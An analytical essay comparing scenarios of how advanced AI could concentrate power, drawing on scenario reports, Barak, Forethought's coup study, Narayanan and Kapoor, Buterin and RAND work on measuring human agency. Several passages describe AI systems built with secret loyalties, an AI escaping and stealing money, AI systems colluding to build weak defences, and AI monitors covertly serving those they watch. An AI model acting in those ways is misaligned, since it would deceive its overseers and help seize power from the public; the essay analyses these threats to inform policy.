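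*AI 2027* describes AI development that is both fast and centralised, so it can't show whether speed or centralisation does more to concentrate power. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) varies the two separately, in five scenarios written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, to help policymakers prepare for several futures. The scenarios differ in how quickly AI improves and how few organisations develop the most advanced systems. Each has two endings, some of which are different in the web version, *The future of AI*.

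In Plateau, the slowest scenario, companies run short of good training data, bigger models bring smaller gains, and AI agents keep losing track of long tasks. Investors pull back while smaller, cheaper models spread to phones and laptops. Early in 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, bets on one last enormous training run.

In the better ending, the run disappoints and AI shares crash. Free open models keep prices low, doctors learn when to distrust an AI diagnosis, and most people have time to adjust. By 2029 AI is a widely available tool that no company dominates.

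In the worse ending, the run succeeds, and four months later a rival releases an open model that is nearly as good. The rival adds safeguards to stop people retraining it for crime, but a group of researchers removes them in December 2027. Criminals then use the model to attack shops, delivery networks and town councils. Governments ban the open release of large models, and small firms have to buy protection from companies with closed models.

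Both endings start with power widely spread and a slow pace of change, but in one the technology stays too weak to do much damage, while in the other governments ignore the danger of open models until they have to ban them. A decentralised world can become centralised this way, after a crisis makes the closed companies look like the safe choice. Reality has already departed from Plateau, in which progress has levelled off by late 2026, because METR's measurements were still rising that autumn.

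### When companies can't be replaced

In the Big AI scenario, which is closer to present conditions, AI agents transform law, finance and programming but still need people to supervise them. Training a leading model costs billions of dollars. A few American firms control the chips, cloud services and apps, and their systems improve as more people use them. In Özcan and colleagues' version, three firms have about 85% of the world market by mid-2027.

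A scenario on the Centre for Future Generations' website has two endings, and both begin with the United States restricting large open models. In the better one, the European Union requires any model developed with public money to be open, and a European company trains one that rivals the best American systems at most common tasks. When the EU resists American lobbying, one big American firm carries out its threat to leave Europe, but the other four stay, and customers who dislike them can switch.

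In the worse ending, which the Centre calls Silicon Blackmail, the American restrictions also apply abroad, so Europe has no good alternative. Two American firms leave in protest at European regulation. The other three press the European Commission to weaken its rules and hint that they might leave too. The Commission refuses, and within weeks the three firms start pausing their services. Europe struggles to keep essential systems running.

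Companies make the same threat to leave in both endings. It fails in the first because their customers can go elsewhere, but here the companies have leverage because governments can't do without them.

Özcan and colleagues' version of Silicon Blackmail is more worrying because nobody loses service. The EU gives in, waters down its data protection rules and presents the result as a victory. Several American states then try to require bias checks on AI systems that make hiring and lending decisions. The companies threaten to leave those states and offer to expand in friendlier ones.

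Suppose a company earns 10 in each of ten states, and would lose 3 in each state where it had to accept the checks. If one state passes the law, leaving costs the company 10. Giving in might encourage all ten states to pass the law, which would cost it 30, so it leaves. If four states act together, leaving would cost it 40, so it does better to accept the checks, even if all ten states then adopt them. Each state alone therefore has reason to fear the company's threat to leave, though a few states together could defeat it.

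By 2029 lawmakers avoid proposals that might upset the companies, so the companies seldom need to threaten anyone. Elections still take place, opposition politicians speak freely and civil liberties remain mostly intact. Voters can still replace the government, but the new one faces the same limits, so politicians can no longer do much of what voters might want.

The better ending in this version, The Agent Economy, isn't especially good. AI does around 40% of the country's cognitive work by 2029, unemployment rises and most of the gains go to people who own capital. The companies have much the same market power as in Silicon Blackmail but don't use it against governments, and Özcan and colleagues don't explain why. The web version is more useful to a policymaker because it gives a cause: governments helped to build a competitor before the companies made their threat.

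### Control against distribution

Europe's open models help in Big AI but cause a disaster in Plateau. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with ties to Harvard and OpenAI, considers this conflict more generally in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay he wrote in his own name. He asks how the arrival of AI could have gone badly by 2030, 2035 or 2040, and worries that a remedy for one disaster may cause another.

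To guard against a terrorist with a virus, governments will want control, with fewer people having access to the best models, more secrecy and limits on open models. Preventing a small group from taking over instead calls for wide access and more openness about how governments and AI companies use their own systems. Barak rejects both extremes but worries more about too much control. He favors narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measured risks.

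He thinks that if things go badly, there will most likely be no single cause. In his example, people blame AI for job losses, and public anger slows the building of data centres. Computing power runs short, so companies keep it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the American government panics and restricts new models to AI companies and security agencies. China starts its own secret programme, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to attack. Each restriction has a reasonable purpose, but together they leave very few people with access to the best AI.

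He doubts that AI will create a permanent underclass in a country that stays democratic, because suffering voters would force the government to act. He is much less sure that democracies will stay democratic. Laws that limit governments were written when officials could not identify every anonymous critic or make millions of decisions automatically. Legislatures and courts have also been slower to adopt AI than the executive, so they may be unable to check a government that acts as fast as its software. He has also warned of a tax agency staffed by AI that never leaks, resigns or blows the whistle when its bosses tell it to pursue their opponents.

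One answer is to give AI systems good values so that they refuse to help. Barak wants AI to have a good character but thinks that relying on it to prevent a takeover is "doomed to fail". He gives several reasons:

- An AI that could stop a takeover would need the freedom to act against its users, for instance by leaking secrets. He doesn't want companies to build that, even if he approves of some human leakers.
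- An AI often can't tell what it is part of. A human official goes home, reads the news and talks to neighbours, while an AI in a secret facility may see only the documents for one task.
- Armies need predictable systems, so there will be pressure to give them models that seldom refuse.

He would use AI to watch the government instead. An AI monitor can read every document, so nobody can hide wrongdoing in a large volume of paperwork. It can also read secret files and then have its memory erased, so it is safer to trust with them than a person. For this to work, Congress, the courts, journalists and ordinary citizens all need strong AI of their own.

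*AI 2027* shows why it matters who receives the monitors' reports. Its committee already has AI assistants reading everyone's logs, but the assistants report to the committee. Barak's proposal would help if the same logs also went to people outside the committee, such as a congressional committee with members from both parties. Somebody would still have to check that the monitors weren't secretly working for the people they were watching.

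Barak's case for wide access is weaker. He argues that if AI is reliable enough for national security, it should be possible to make it safe enough to sell to the public. But a few hundred vetted analysts are much less likely to misuse a system than a billion strangers, and Barak accepts that the two settings face different attacks. He replies that failures in closed settings are easier to miss, and that criminals may stay away from systems that monitor them. Monitoring may deter a spy who fears exposure, but it would do less to deter an attacker who doesn't expect to survive.

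### Why taking power used to need many people

In August 1991 senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Crowds gathered around the Russian parliament building, and an elite unit that was supposed to storm it refused. The coup collapsed within three days. Its leaders held some of the most powerful posts in the country, but they needed other people to carry out their orders.

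Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize a state without the cooperation of many other people. They argue this could happen even in an established democracy.

Plotters are usually safer if fewer people know about the plot. Suppose each person whose help they need has an independent 1% chance of refusing or telling someone. The chance that everyone cooperates is under 1% if the plot needs 500 people, and 82% if it needs 20. The real odds differ because people influence one another. One refusal can lead to others, and fear can keep everyone quiet. Many coups have succeeded despite needing hundreds of participants.

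The study identifies three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

1. Leaders of governments or armies could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them alone.
2. People who run an AI project could build in secret loyalties, so that the systems appear to serve everyone but really serve them.
3. A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons, and use it to gain power until they can take over.

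A leader could gain an army's loyalty without breaking any rule. *AI 2027* points out that a president, as commander-in-chief, could claim the right to command military AI. A chief executive whose AI obeys him could order it to make the next version secretly loyal to him, which would probably be legal today. Managers already strengthen their position by hiring loyal people, but an AI could be more loyal than any employee.

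Davidson and his co-authors want AI developers to set and enforce rules against using AI to seize power, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent parties. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. If four companies each supply a quarter of an army's drones, a hidden loyalty in one company's software affects only a quarter of the drones instead of all of them.

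*AI 2027* adds that designers could train military AI to obey the law and to leave a genuine constitutional crisis to human soldiers. Barak objects to AI that leaks information or decides who should govern, but an AI can refuse to fire on a parliament without doing either. His concern about limited information still applies, since an order to move drones to a certain street may look routine. So does his prediction that armies will ask for systems that seldom refuse. A rule against taking part in coups would therefore be most reliable if a law required it and someone outside the army tested whether the AI followed it.

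Powerful people and companies have their own reasons to support such safeguards. A general doesn't want the president's AI to replace him, and a company doesn't want to lose out to a rival that has secretly captured the government. Mutual fear produced the committee's rules in *AI 2027*, and it could produce better ones in a country with more centres of power. It protects the public best when judges, opposition parties and state governments share it, and not only the members of a single committee.

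### What a slower pace changes

Slow progress helps most against exclusive access. If a company makes a year's progress every week, as OpenBrain does in September 2027, a two-month lead equals more than eight years of ordinary research. At 1.9 times the usual pace, METR's central estimate for Anthropic in 2026, the same lead equals less than four months. Rivals can close a gap that small, and governments can buy a system almost as good from someone else. But slow progress doesn't help if the law keeps rivals out. In Barak's example, the government gives a few people exclusive access by stopping everyone else from using new models.

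A slow transition also gives auditors more time to check each version of a system for secret loyalties before the next one replaces it. But a loyalty they miss has longer to spread to new versions and more ministries.

A slow transition helps least in stopping leaders from replacing people with AI, because they can do it lawfully and gradually. An army might buy its first AI systems to keep soldiers out of danger, and more later because recruitment is difficult. In the arithmetic above, reducing the number of people a plot needs from 500 to 400 raises the chance that all of them cooperate from under 1% to about 2%, which would worry almost no one. Reducing it to 100 raises the chance to 37%. Most of the protection that comes from needing many people is lost in the later stages, when the army is used to replacing soldiers and may have few ways to manage without the machines. A slow transition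 gives a parliament years to require a minimum number of human soldiers or several suppliers, but no single purchase makes the need for such rules obvious.

Some of the people who wrote *AI 2027* now argue for a deliberate slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July 2026 plan by Thomas Larsen and others under which superintelligence would arrive over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The major powers would agree on a slowdown that each could verify, and several companies in several countries would advance together. The plan's writers expect this to reduce the risks of concentrated power, loss of control, and a shock to jobs. Keeping several companies in the race matters because if a single project led throughout the decade, the slowdown would only give it more time to entrench its power.

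Barak thinks a verified pause should remain an option but is less confident about what the extra time would achieve. Governments reacted to Covid within weeks but have been slow to deal with climate change for decades. If voters see AI as a gradual and disputed problem like climate change, a pause may not produce much adaptation. Inspectors would also need intrusive powers to catch cheating, and someone could abuse those powers.

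Barak adds that a pause could protect whichever companies are ahead when it begins. Similarly, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still recognises as nuclear powers only the five states that tested a weapon before 1967. Barak thinks the bargain was worth it for nuclear weapons but may not be for AI, which has far more peaceful uses.

The Diplomacy scenario of Özcan and colleagues shows how a sensible agreement could also concentrate power. An AI system escapes and steals about $140,000, and the scare leads to international cooperation. By the end of 2031, dozens of countries have signed a treaty that allows only licensed companies to build the most advanced AI. The companies must accept inspections and pay a 25% tax, which the treaty countries share according to population and need. Growth speeds up and many people get better health care. This is the better ending, which they call Licensed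 Utopia, but only a few companies get through the bureaucracy, and many people worry about how powerful those companies have become. When the European Union proposes moving the models into secure public data centres, the companies and some governments object that this would hurt growth.

The licensed companies gain their power lawfully. The treaty makes AI safer and pays for public services, and the companies that can meet its requirements become too important to confront. Citizens might find this harder to resist than a coup, because soldiers can refuse to take part in a coup and crowds can gather to oppose it, but people rarely protest when a ministry renews a licence. For over sixty years, poll taxes and literacy tests, which were also ordinary laws, helped keep most Black citizens in the American South from voting.

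A slow transition therefore makes a sudden seizure of power less likely but gives those who already have an advantage more time to make it permanent. Which effect is stronger probably depends on when governments act, because their leverage over the companies shrinks as their economies come to rely on AI. In 2026 most American businesses still used AI lightly or not at all, so a government could insist on outside audits, several suppliers or expiring licences without bringing its economy to a halt. In Silicon Blackmail, the EU tries to tighten its rules late in 2027, when its largest companies already depend on AI for their main operations, and ends up weakening the rules instead.

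## Whether optimistic scenarios assume accountable institutions

In Silicon Blackmail, Europe's governments adapt to AI by giving way to the companies that sell it. People who expect the transition to go better also rely heavily on regulators, courts and governments, and they may simply have assumed that these bodies will serve the public.

A reader can check whether an optimistic scenario assumes accountable institutions by finding each step where an institution has to act. At each step, the reader can ask who the institution answers to, and whether the good outcome would still follow if it served whoever paid for it.

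Two optimistic texts from 2025 are worth checking for whether they assume accountable institutions. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for slow change. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it two weeks after *AI 2027* came out. *My response to AI 2027*, by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, relies on strong defences instead of slow change.

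### Where regulators enter the case for slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades because each new capability has to pass through several slow stages. Developers build it into a product, people learn to use the product, and firms and laws adapt. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines. Progress is slower still where mistakes can kill. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

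They argue that because most harm comes from using AI, these slow stages offer many chances to prevent it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) says the stages give "us" many points of leverage, and defines "us" as individuals, organisations, institutions and policymakers. These groups often want different things. A hospital chain and its nurses can both influence how the chain uses AI, but if the chain wants fewer nurses, it matters a great deal which of them decides.

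They rely on regulators most when they discuss races between companies. A firm may skip safety tests because customers can't judge its product and the harm falls on other people. Suppose skipping the tests saves the firm 10 and does 30 of harm to others. A regulator who makes the firm pay for the harm removes its reason to skip the tests, and then, as they put it, "the race goes away". But officials who hope to work for the industry might set the penalty at 5. The firm would still gain 5 by skipping the tests, and its rivals would be under pressure to do the same.

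Self-driving cars are their example of regulation that helped. Waymo introduced its cars cautiously and has the best safety record, while Cruise moved faster, had worse results and lost its licence. They contrast this with social media, where companies arguably neglected safety and regulators were slow to act. When a car hits someone, it is clear who made it, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds have done.

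Gradual disempowerment is much closer to the social media case. A graduate can't prove that she missed out on a job offer because of AI, and nobody can say when a town council stopped needing its residents. Regulators have handled this kind of harm badly even without pressure from a powerful industry.

Today's institutions also don't answer equally to everyone. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States from 1981 to 2002 and found that average citizens' views had almost no influence on policy once they allowed for what rich people and organised interests wanted. Critics replied that the middle class and the rich had wanted the same thing on about nine in ten of these questions, and that the middle class won nearly half of the rest. People can therefore get much of what they want from institutions that mainly answer to somebody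 else, as long as both groups want the same things. AI could end that agreement. For example, if the rich stopped needing educated workers, they might stop supporting schools that everyone else still wanted.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor ask for

Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that existing institutions are good enough. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction" and say that reforming sluggish institutions is much less certain than changing users' habits. American air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not replacing it have become obvious.

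The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) says that the United States has spent decades adding procedures and points at which somebody can block a decision, and admits that "we are not great at normal policymaking". It calls on government for resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. This takes legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, which the federal government handles poorly. The paper adds that people who see AI as normal and people who see it as abnormal agree on requirements for transparency and auditing, but that the federal government has yet to take concrete action even on those.

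Their proposals also include disclosure rules, whistleblower protection and support for a free press, which would help the public find out what companies are doing. So they call for accountable institutions more than they assume them. But the good outcome still depends on somebody adopting these proposals, and slow diffusion doesn't give those in power a reason to do so.

In "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if their view of AI is right, inequality, job losses, mass surveillance, the concentration of power and the decline of democracy matter far more than the catastrophes that most AI safety researchers study. They point out that the Industrial Revolution brought harsh working conditions and exploitation. They compare their concern with Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks, but her account relies partly on attackers, while they worry about "the current path of capitalism".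 They think these harms would be extremely serious but probably not existential. Kulveit and his co-authors might accept most of the list, but the two groups differ on whether people could still reverse the damage after losing their influence.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that policies keeping powerful AI within a few companies, such as developer licences and bans on open models, would themselves centralise power. They expect these policies to reduce competition and leave many products dependent on the same model, so that one flaw could affect them all, as when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers at those few companies would have the access needed to study the models' safety.

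Enforcement would also become more intrusive. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but nothing similar limits AI, and the 2026 essay estimates that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best. As training gets cheaper, governments would have to monitor more people to maintain the same restrictions. The next powerful technology would bring the same demands, so an emergency measure could become a permanent expansion of state power. The essay does accept some limits, including American controls on chip exports and perhaps testing models before release.

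They also describe a case in which a government gave such powers up. In the 1990s American officials treated encryption software as a weapon, restricted its export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive decisions later ended most of the restrictions. Citizens who wanted privacy won, but so did companies that wanted to sell things online, so the case is weaker evidence that courts would protect people whose interests no large company shared.

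### Whether overseeing AI will remain a job

Narayanan and Kapoor's most important prediction for this debate is that a growing share of jobs will consist of controlling AI, which includes specifying what a system should do and checking what it has done. If they are right, firms will still need human labor, which workers can withhold, and much of the case for gradual disempowerment fails. Badly run institutions would also be less dangerous, because workers could put pressure on them.

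They base the prediction partly on history. Most jobs before the Industrial Revolution were manual, whereas many factory workers now monitor assembly lines, program robots and deal with breakdowns. They also cite Karen Levy's point that truck drivers inspect and repair their vehicles, guard the freight and talk to customers. Software that can drive on a motorway doesn't do these other tasks. Automation makes a product cheaper, so they expect people to move to tasks machines can't yet do. They also expect firms to pay for control because poorly controlled AI will make too many expensive mistakes.

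They picture auditors testing systems periodically, monitoring software alerting a person when something looks wrong, and automatic cut-offs stopping any system that exceeds set limits. They also mention using simple, reliable AI systems to supervise more capable ones. They don't picture a person approving every decision, because they expect that check to become a formality, as it does for Laine's office workers, or to lose out to cheaper, less safe alternatives.

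These methods are attractive because they take less of people's time, but for the same reason they could keep humans in control of AI while leaving most people with no labor to withhold. Suppose a freight company has a hundred dispatchers, and each can now oversee AI that does the work of ten. Ten dispatchers could then run the business. The other ninety would all keep their jobs only if the company grew tenfold. Otherwise, they would have to find work that AI hadn't taken over.

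A few remaining human overseers might be powerful. In January 2019, about ten American air traffic controllers stayed home after a month without pay. Flights into New York's LaGuardia airport stopped for a time, and within hours President Trump agreed to end a 35-day government shutdown. But when most of the country's controllers went on strike in August 1981, President Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them and kept much of the traffic moving with supervisors and military controllers, whom the government had prepared as replacements. An AI system that could stand in for human overseers for a few weeks, even badly, would give employers the same advantage.

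During the 2019 government shutdown, air traffic controllers also helped about 800,000 other federal employees who had missed their pay, because they all wanted to be paid. People who oversee AI would have less in common with people who have no job.

The dispute is largely about whether the need for human oversight will last or is only a stage. Narayanan and Kapoor leave this open. They describe a world with much more advanced AI than today's and say of what comes after it, "We do not know." They argue that someone living at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for factories but not for computers. That is a reasonable limit for a forecast, but Kulveit and Laine worry most about the period it leaves out.

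The pessimists can't show that the need for human overseers will end, either. It would help to know whether each system needs fewer overseers as AI improves, and whether firms that cut oversight lose more through mistakes than they save in wages. METR's finding that models are still weak where success is a matter of judgement favours Narayanan and Kapoor for now. But in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. The speed-up METR measured at Anthropic may be an early sign of such self-improvement, though it is far from proof.

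### Buterin's balance of power

Buterin accepts most of the technology in *AI 2027* for the sake of argument and asks why only the leading AI benefits from it. In the story, medicine cures most diseases by 2029, yet people have no defence against a biological attack in 2030. He estimates that better air in buildings could cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, rapid testing and quarantine threefold, and a modest boost to immune systems 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold reduction. Someone with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others if none of them is immune, so even measles would barely spread.

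He makes similar arguments about computer security and persuasion. Software companies with good AI could find flaws before attackers did, and people could run AI on their own devices to warn them of manipulation. None of this would guarantee safety, but an attacker who expected only partial success would have less reason to try.

A slower pace strengthens Buterin's case. In an interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, he said that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth itself accelerates, a small lead gets bigger. If capability doubles every year, a company three months ahead has systems about 19% more capable than its rival's. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes its systems eight times as capable. Steady growth therefore protects rivals that already have strong AI much more than it protects a town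 that has none.

Buterin's conditions for defence rely on institutions to act. The leading AI must not be able to hack everyone's defences at once, or control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. It also must not control all the local authorities in charge of physical security. On this last condition, he writes that "Governments could get lazy and all depend on Palantir", an American company that sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces, or they could combine local technology with open-source tools. He says that "we" simply need to make the right choice.

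This "we" is as vague as the one in Narayanan and Kapoor's guide. A police chief choosing a supplier answers to a mayor, and the best-advertised product may suit them both, whatever residents think of it. Buterin allows that a local authority might itself be an AI. He requires local authorities to be independent of the leading AI but doesn't require them to be accountable to the people they protect, so two hundred well-defended dictatorships could satisfy all of his conditions.

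The kind of defence Buterin prefers does reduce this danger. Universal surveillance could stop attacks by finding the attackers first, but he would rather make potential victims harder to hurt, which he calls "armor the sheep". For example, a government can't use air filters in schools to spy on parents. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), he discusses "sanctuary technology", his term for technology that keeps people safe and helps them coordinate without taking away their freedom. It would help people oppose their rulers, though it would not make those rulers depend on them.

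He also suggests a shortcut that would work badly in a slow transition. Since giving everyone protective AI within a few years would be hard, he argues that it might be enough to protect the direct decision-makers, such as politicians, civil servants and some programmers, because everything important in *AI 2027* happens within one election cycle. In a twenty-year transition, voters would make several important decisions themselves, and they would be less protected against manipulation than the officials asking for their votes.

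Another weakness is that AI systems would design much of the defence. They could deliberately build weak defences if the leading systems cooperated with one another, or if one company's AI produced most of the filters and security software. Buterin proposes spreading the technology widely and supporting publicly run AI, so that somebody can keep up with the leader. He considers a single dominant AI dangerous even if its makers intended it to be safe.

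He thinks the main risk comes from actors close to the military, who will try to exempt themselves from any treaty that limits advanced hardware. He insists that nobody should allow this but doesn't explain who could prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. These are serious gaps in both arguments, because replacing people in armies and police forces does the most to free rulers from depending on the public.

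### If institutions follow the money

In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *We need not focus so much on AI technology*, one expert argues that any technology will produce the outcomes that the surrounding economic and political system rewards. He recalls that the internet's early supporters expected it to spread power widely, but a few conglomerates now own the main platforms. A simple way to apply this to both optimistic arguments is to suppose that every institution adapts to suit whoever funds it.

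| Optimistic conclusion | If institutions serve their funders |
| --- | --- |
| AI takes decades to transform the economy. | Mostly holds, since firms still need time to reorganise. Weaker regulators might allow risky uses sooner. |
| Regulation ends races to cut corners on safety. | Holds for dangers that also threaten the funders or drive away customers, but not for harm to people who can't pay or can't prove the cause. |
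| Governments share the gains through taxes and safety nets. | Fails unless the funders want to pay. |
| Restricting AI to a few companies would be dangerous. | Becomes more convincing, because the funders would influence who got the licences. |
| Strong defences stop one AI from conquering everyone. | Holds if the funders are rivals and buy from different suppliers. |
| Most people keep a say in how society changes. | Depends on whether anyone still needs their work or their money. |

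Optimistic scenarios' conclusions about physical safety depend least on accountable institutions, because rich people can also die in a pandemic or a plane crash and so have reason to prevent them. The scenarios' conclusions about who gets the money and who makes decisions depend much more on accountability.

In the early years, though, the public still helps fund the government. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes bring in more than 80% of US federal revenue, and much of that comes from wages, so even a government that cared only about its funding would have good reason to look after workers in 2026. The two optimistic arguments are therefore strongest at the beginning of a slow transition and weaken as income moves from wages to the owners of AI.

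### Do the pessimists assume that institutions fail?

Pessimistic scenarios also depend on institutions behaving in particular ways. Kulveit and his co-authors start with institutions that serve people fairly well and try to show why they would stop doing so. But at several points the pessimistic scenarios depend on everybody failing at once. The story of the town where Hammer Co. closed its jobs to people assumes that the national government let counties undercut one another. In Laine's scenario, no American town manages to hand out robot licences fairly.

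Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to doubt that countries will race to weaken their safety rules. Most accidents caused by careless use of AI would hurt people in the country that allowed it, so a government would gain little by being lax. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, and fear of accidents turned voters in many countries against nuclear power. Despite talk of competition with China, American state legislatures considered about 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens.

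This argument works well for accidents but less well for taxes and jobs, where countries can gain by undercutting one another. Dafoe (2022) adds that it is especially hard for institutions to adapt when an issue touches on deep social conflicts, and counts security competition between great powers among the hardest problems to govern. The pessimists' assumption is therefore most plausible for armies and for taxes on companies that can easily move, and much less plausible for a town's licensing rules, which a rival town can copy without losing anything.

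### Reforms that met slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor list five American industries in which companies once competed by neglecting safety: steamboats, aviation, meatpacking, garment factories and mining. They treat all five as races that regulation could stop, but they don't discuss why governments acted, and the reasons differed.

Steamboat passengers came from every class, and a US senator died when one of the boats blew up in 1833. Congress passed a weak steamboat safety law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852. In the 1920s, aircraft companies asked for federal rules because nervous people wouldn't buy tickets. Neither reform depended on workers having leverage, because steamboat accidents endangered customers and lawmakers, and aircraft companies stood to gain from regulation.

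Meatpacking is a clearer example of how a reform can leave people out. Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle* (1906) to draw attention to how Chicago's packing companies treated their workers, who had lost a major strike in 1904. Readers were more upset about what was in the meat. Within months Congress passed laws on meat inspection and on food and drugs, which protected consumers but did almost nothing for the workers.

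Garment workers did better. In 1911 a fire at the Triangle factory in New York killed 146 people, many of them trapped behind a locked door. Most were young immigrant women, who couldn't vote. But about 20,000 garment workers had gone on strike in the winter of 1909, the unions were growing, and the city's politicians wanted working men's votes. New York passed more than thirty labour and safety laws in the next few years. Public horror at the fire clearly mattered too, and nobody can say whether it mattered more than the strike.

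Coal miners relied on their own leverage most directly. The federal Bureau of Mines opened in 1910 after a series of disasters, but its inspectors had no right to enter a mine until 1941. In November 1968 an explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 men. The following February about 40,000 miners in the state stopped work until the governor signed a law compensating those with black lung, a disease caused by coal dust. By the end of 1969, when coal generated nearly half of the country's electricity, Congress had passed a strict mine safety law.

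British factory laws are the best evidence that reform doesn't always require the people it protects to have leverage. Parliament didn't appoint factory inspectors until 1833, 62 years after Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill. That year's law protected children, who had no power, at a time when most adult mill workers couldn't vote. The workers did campaign for shorter hours, with allies among evangelical Christians and landowners. In 1846, manufacturers won a fight to abolish tariffs on grain. The next year, many landowners voted to limit women and teenagers to ten hours a day in textile mills, which cost the landowners nothing and annoyed the manufacturers.

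Divisions among elites could also help people in a slow AI transition. Publishers already want payment from AI companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest rules that would force the two sides to negotiate. But people who rely on such allies may wait a long time. Parliament took 62 years to send inspectors to the mills, and several generations of children worked there before then.

American farmers and small businesses, who had votes, pushed for the Sherman Act of 1890 to restrain monopolies, but for years it did not work as they intended. In 1894 the federal government used it against the leaders of a national rail strike. Standard Oil was not broken up until 1911, and in 1914 Congress tried to exempt unions from the law, which was meant for their employers. Congress had responded to a new kind of company, but courts and officials decided whom the law would restrain.

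Bismarck's government introduced social insurance in 1883, while it was banning socialist organisations. Acemoglu and Robinson explain the policy by the constant threat of revolt. All men over 25 could vote for the German parliament, but it couldn't dismiss the chancellor. Workers therefore gained real benefits but little control over the government.

These cases are too few and too well known to show how often reform succeeds. They suggest that governments regulate most readily when influential people share the danger. When a reform would move money or power from employers to workers, it has usually helped if the workers could strike, vote or frighten people. A contributor to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Essays* thinks that if AI concentrates power, only an organised and informed public can counterbalance it. The miners and garment workers were organised mainly because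 they worked together, and an AI economy might give people fewer chances to work together.

Workers can keep a legal protection after losing the bargaining power that won it. American coal mines employ far fewer people than they did in 1969, and a miners' strike would no longer threaten the country's electricity supply. In spring 2025 the federal government laid off most of the staff who screened miners for black lung. A miner in West Virginia sued, and a judge ordered the government to restore the programme. He won because Congress had written the screening into law in 1969, when miners were powerful, and because a court was still willing to enforce that law against the government.

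## First measurements of people's leverage

People can lose leverage long before their living standards fall, so measuring living standards alone would miss the change. To find out whether a slow AI transition is taking power away from people, researchers have to measure how much people still decide, how much employers need them, and whether they can see and enforce the rules. They have begun to do this, mostly with data that companies and statistical agencies collect for other purposes.

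### Who makes the decision

Most tests of new AI models measure what the models can do and how safe they are. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose measuring how organisations' use of these models affects human decision-making. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision. A coalition is decisive if it gets its way whenever its members agree, and a decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human.

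Take a council committee of five people who allocate housing by majority vote. Any three of them can decide, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all entirely human. AI could weaken the members in each of the ways that Moon and Boudreaux describe:

- Human disenfranchisement: the council abolishes two seats because software now does much of the work. Any two of the remaining three members can decide.
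- AI enfranchisement: AI systems take two of the five seats. There are still ten minimal coalitions, but only one of them has no AI in it. If the two systems always vote alike, they need to win over just one human.
- Agenda control: all five people keep their votes, but software cuts two hundred applications to a shortlist of ten. The members can't house a family that the software left out, so any coalition that wants to help a particular family now needs the software too.

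In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of these because people don't know about the options they never see. Counting the committee's votes would not reveal it.

In the model, the erosion ends when one minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Boudreaux describes this as a world where AI systems are in control and would have to decide to give power back. People might have lost the skills to take back control, and removing AI from so many procedures would be expensive. But the mathematical definition would also fit a handful of executives with obedient AI, so the same measurements could give warning of either AI control or concentrated human power.

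Counting coalitions measures only people's formal power, so Laine's office workers, who sign whatever the AI proposes, would still count as deciders. Boudreaux's warning signs help with this. He would look at how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and whether a system handles one task or many. If people were gradually losing control, overrides would become rarer, decisions would get faster and AI systems would take on more tasks.

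Overrides could also become rarer because the AI was improving. Suppose a benefits office handles 1,000 claims, the AI gets 100 of them wrong, and staff correct 80, an override rate of 8%. A few years later the rate has fallen to 1.6%, or 16 corrections. Staff still catch 80% of the AI's mistakes if it now gets only 20 claims wrong, but only 16% if it still gets 100 wrong. To find out which, the office would have to ask staff to judge a sample of claims before they saw the AI's answer. Boudreaux similarly sets out his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

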